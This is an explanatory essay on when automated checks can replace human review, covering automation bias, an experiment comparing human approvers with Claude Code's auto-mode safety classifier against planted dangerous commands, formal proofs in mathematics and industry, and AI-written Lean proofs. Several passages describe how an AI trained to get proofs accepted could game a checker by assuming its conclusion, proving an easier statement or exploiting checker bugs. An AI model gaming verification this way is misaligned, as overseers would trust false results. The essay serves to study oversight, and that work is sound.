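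People who check a machine's work are also prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept the machine's answer even when they can see evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked students to watch gauges during a simulated flight. Some also had a computer that alerted them to events that needed a response, but it missed six. Students without the computer responded correctly to those six events 97% of the time, and students with it 59% of the time, although everyone's gauges were accurate.

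Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's wrong suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists by giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

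### Approving an agent's commands

By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask programmers for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them.

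An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a learned classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions without asking the user. Its published totals imply these results:

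| | Person rejected the command | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Using both the people and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so the people added almost nothing. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed. They caught six, which suggests that some commands look harmless to both.

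Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the tool. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than programmers on their own computers. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

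Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Many of these rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people still read proposals that are rare and involve a real choice. A company with limited human attention should probably have people review plans and the rules that a guard enforces, rather than every command.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual users in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. After Anthropic improved auto mode's classifier, it still missed 7% of a set of attacks that the research company Apollo had designed to defeat it. The case for using the classifier is that typical users miss far more, but that doesn't guarantee it will catch any particular attack.

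### Kepler, the Paris metro and Airbus

In a few cases, formal proof has replaced work that people found too long or too tedious. One case involved the Kepler conjecture of 1611, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, after working with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and depended on about three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

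The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to 12 referees. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check all the calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy, and the journal published the proof without a complete check.

Hales then organised a project to rewrite the whole argument in steps small enough for a computer to check. It finished in 2014, and 22 people signed the resulting paper, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. They had to invent the argument, break it down and write it in a formal language. They also had to check that the final formal statement was Kepler's conjecture. This check was a much smaller job than the referees' because the statement takes only a few lines, plus the definitions it uses.

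Engineers at Matra Transport proved the correctness of the safety-critical software for the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998. They wrote it in B, a method in which engineers refine an abstract description in stages until it becomes a program, proving at each stage that the new version still satisfies the previous one. *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006), by B's inventor Jean-Raymond Abrial, reports that the program had 86,000 lines and needed 27,800 proofs. A computer found about 92% of these automatically, and people guided it through the other 2,250 or so in about seven months of work.

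Matra skipped unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. Behm and colleagues (1999) report in *Météor* that later tests of the complete system found no faults in the proved software. People still translated the railway's safety requirements into B and ran those later tests. The proofs assumed that the computers would calculate correctly, so the designers used processors that attach a check code to each number and can detect a wrong result.

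Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs when it developed the A380. For each small function, engineers wrote down what had to be true before it ran and what it had to guarantee afterwards. A tool then tried to prove the guarantee for every allowed input, whereas a unit test checks only one. Engineers completed the proofs that the tool couldn't, and they still tested the assembled software on the aircraft's own computers.

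DO-333, an aviation standard from 2011, sets conditions for this practice. The manufacturer must show that the proof method is sound and that its assumptions hold. If the proof covers the source code, the manufacturer must also show that the compiled program behaves the same way.

### Letting an untrusted AI write the proof

The Kepler project took more than a decade, but recent proofs have been formalised much faster. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof was in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The company's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had gone almost as quickly a month earlier. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents took about 88 hours to find that proof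 and another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean.

People can rely on such a proof without trusting the AI because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He said finding these factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone can confirm them with one multiplication, without trusting the person who supplied them or knowing how they were found.

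A proof checker does something similar for arguments. Its core is a small program called the kernel, which contains a short list of rules, such as "if A is true and A implies B, then B is true." The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of these rules. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that anything an AI makes up can waste time and computing power but can't get a false proof accepted, as long as the checker works.

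An AI could still get round the checker by adding the conclusion as an extra assumption, or by proving an easier statement that resembles the original. OpenAI took precautions against both when it published ten results in August 2026, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The release lists each main theorem with the basic assumptions it uses, and anyone can run the proofs through a second, independent kernel. To check whether the formal theorems match the claims, a reader needs to read 12 statements instead of 249 pages. At the time, AI agents had reviewed the material but human peer review hadn't started.

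Someone has to read those statements, because one that looks right to a mathematician may mean something different in Lean. For convenience, Lean treats 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers and defines 1 divided by 0 as 0. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

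This work has also grown too large for people to check by reading. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines. A person reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 12 years to read them. By November, Anthropic could repeat the work in 30 hours. Experts who examined the result concluded that it was sound. In contrast, Quanta Magazine describes a paper from May, in which Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, as riddled with errors.

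Formal checking also finds mistakes that reviewers missed. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups. No one person had fully understood the proof, which covers tens of thousands of pages. Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, but all were minor and correctable, so the mathematicians had still reached the right answer.

### AI-written proofs about software

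Proofs about programs used to be too expensive for most companies. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of code, and the proof that the code meets its specification has about 165,000. Updating the proof for one new feature took about a person-year.

AI now does much of this work. Donaldson had never used Lean, but with AI's help he quickly completed a sizeable proof in it. He thinks the best models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement, and that AI may soon be able to repair proofs automatically as programs change. He is less hopeful that AI will help with fully automatic verification methods that explore every state a program can reach, because even a clever model can't reduce the number of states.

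His current project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. This software is a good target because it has an exact specification. The fast version should give every possible next token the same probability as the mathematical definition of the network does. A proof of this kind could have exposed the approximate method that sometimes dropped Claude's most likely token in 2025, but it would not show that the most likely token was a good answer.

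### Correct but not understood

A proof can be correct before any expert understands it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, who proved an earlier result in the area, writes that he presumes OpenAI's new proof is right because there is a Lean version, but he will need time to digest it. OpenAI also seems to consider a checked proof only a start. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the local smoothing paper and two others "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

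STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has had to decide how well authors should understand the work they submit. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to solve important problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. Such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for the 2027 conference, up from about 800, and received 1,665 even after limiting each author to five.

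STOC allows authors to use AI, but its *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and makes the authors responsible for the submission. Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the main ideas. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Reviewers can use AI to check proofs, though the organisers want it to support their judgment rather than replace it.

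These rules separate two jobs that peer review used to combine. A machine can check whether the proof is right, and the video is evidence that somebody understands it, though imperfect evidence because an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote. STOC calls the rules an experiment.

### What escapes a proof

Verified software has fewer faults where the proof applies. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers by generating random programs and comparing the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They also spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, and found faults in the unverified parts but none in the verified parts.

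The remaining faults tend to be where the proved part meets everything else. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data or run a service. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they report 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results:

| Where the fault was | Bugs |
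|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the operating system or network | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols. One system's proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but real networks sometimes do. The researchers then wrote a tool to test the boundaries between verified code and the assumptions behind its proof, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. So engineers who have a proof still need tests, but they can concentrate them on a small part of the system.

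Checkers have faults too. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Donaldson describes how researchers found 50 bugs in Frama-C, a tool that analyses C code, by feeding it randomly generated programs. His own group found several faults in commercial tools that engineers use to approve chip designs. Some made a tool reject two designs as different when they were equivalent. The researchers could often exploit such a fault to make the tool "prove" something false.

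Donaldson isn't fully convinced that such bugs do much harm in practice. An honest user is unlikely to write a false proof that happens to fit a rare bug. This argument is weaker for an AI trained to get proofs accepted, because it may make millions of attempts and will sometimes succeed by exploiting the checker. Running each proof through a second kernel, written by other people, makes this much less likely.

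A checker can't help if the specification is wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Experts make subtler versions of this mistake. Researchers had proved that the handshake by which a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network was secure, including that it kept the encryption key secret. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which reset some counters and let the attacker decrypt messages. The attack didn't contradict the proof, because the key stayed secret and the proof didn't cover when a device should install it.

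### Judging work that has no specification

Much of what people check has no specification. For example, nobody can write down what makes one research proposal better than another in a form that a kernel could apply. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could nevertheless judge proposals for AI safety research. The models had to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

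With only 92 pairs, even 60% is weak evidence of skill. Random guessing would score at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. The human figure also shows that experts often disagree, so the labels are an imperfect standard. But the test gives no reason to let these models choose research projects by themselves, even though similar models write proofs that few people could.

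Developers can still automate parts of a paper reviewer's job. A program can rerun a paper's code, check that its tables add up and send its theorems to a proof checker. That leaves reviewers more time to consider whether the research was worth doing.

### When a machine's check is enough

These cases suggest four conditions under which a formal check can take over from a person.

People must be able to read the specification, because nothing else will catch a mistake in it. The statements of the Kepler conjecture and OpenAI's 12 theorems are easy to read. A short specification also lets more people check it. If each reader had the same 29% chance of noticing an error as the medical reviewers, and they read independently, ten readers would all miss it about 3% of the time. Readers can also try the specification on examples, such as an empty list. Line 14's requirements were much longer, so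 its engineers had to put correspondingly more work into them.

The program that checks a proof, called the kernel, should be small and independent of whatever wrote the proof. If an AI could edit the kernel, or if the kernel were itself a large learned model, people would still have to trust an AI. Auto mode doesn't meet this condition, so Anthropic can give only a measured error rate for it.

The system that engineers prove correct also has to match the one that runs. Most of the bugs in the distributed systems came from mismatches between the two, and proofs about neural networks have the same weakness. Matra's check codes and Airbus's tests on real hardware both helped to reduce such mismatches.

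Finally, someone must be responsible for the specification. A kernel can't detect that a city has moved a bus stop or that more passengers now use wheelchairs. The person responsible needs the time, information and authority to watch for such changes, decide whether they require a new specification, and stop the system in the meantime.

On the shuttle bus, a machine could take over checking that the braking program always allows enough distance for a given speed. A person would still have to decide whether the camera network recognises enough kinds of people, because there is no specification to check that against. Many of the scenes that Waymo's cars send to remote staff also need a person's judgement for this reason.

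When a job doesn't meet these conditions, a company can still compare people and machines on cases where it knows the right answer, as Anthropic did with planted commands. It should count false alarms as well as misses, and repeat the comparison after each update. If the machine does much better, the company may be right to use it, but it has evidence only about the kinds of cases it tested and no proof about the rest.

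### If nobody understands the proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected to program verification in their 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, teach it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for thousands of pages of tedious detail about a program. They also pointed out that real programs keep changing, and saw no reason why a changed program would be easier to verify than the original.

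Small kernels have weakened the first argument, since people can now trust a proof that nobody has read, and AI has weakened the second by making new proofs easier to produce. But when an assumption behind a proof fails, people who never understood the proof may not know what else has stopped being true or what to do about it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) makes a similar point about mathematics. Aaronson thinks people could do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers once they understood them, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding to AI as well.

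Defenders of formal proof can reply that people need to understand the assumptions but can leave checking the steps to the machine. Suppose a proof that the bus always stops in time assumes that its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. The proof may be a million lines long, but any engineer can read this one-line assumption. If ice cuts the figure to 2, engineers can change that line and ask for a new proof. If the checker accepts a proof only for speeds below 15 kilometres an hour, they have learned the new speed limit without reading the million lines. They couldn't do this with an inspector's general impression that the bus was safe.

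This reply works well when engineers have written the assumption down and have time to redo the proof, but it is weaker in an emergency. Bloomfield and Rushby treat recovery from failures as a strategy in its own right, which matters most for new technologies that people are still learning to use. They say it isn't directly applicable where even one failure would be unacceptable. Recovery also requires people who know the system deeply, and Donaldson expects AI to make such people rarer. He thinks someone who can ask a model for help with every difficulty will progress faster but understand less in the long run.

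A guard can check some of a proof's assumptions while the system runs. The bus could measure its grip each time it brakes and slow down if the grip falls below the value in the proof. But engineers can only write down and monitor the assumptions they have thought of. If the bus malfunctions for a reason the guard doesn't cover, its operator will need people who know how it works.
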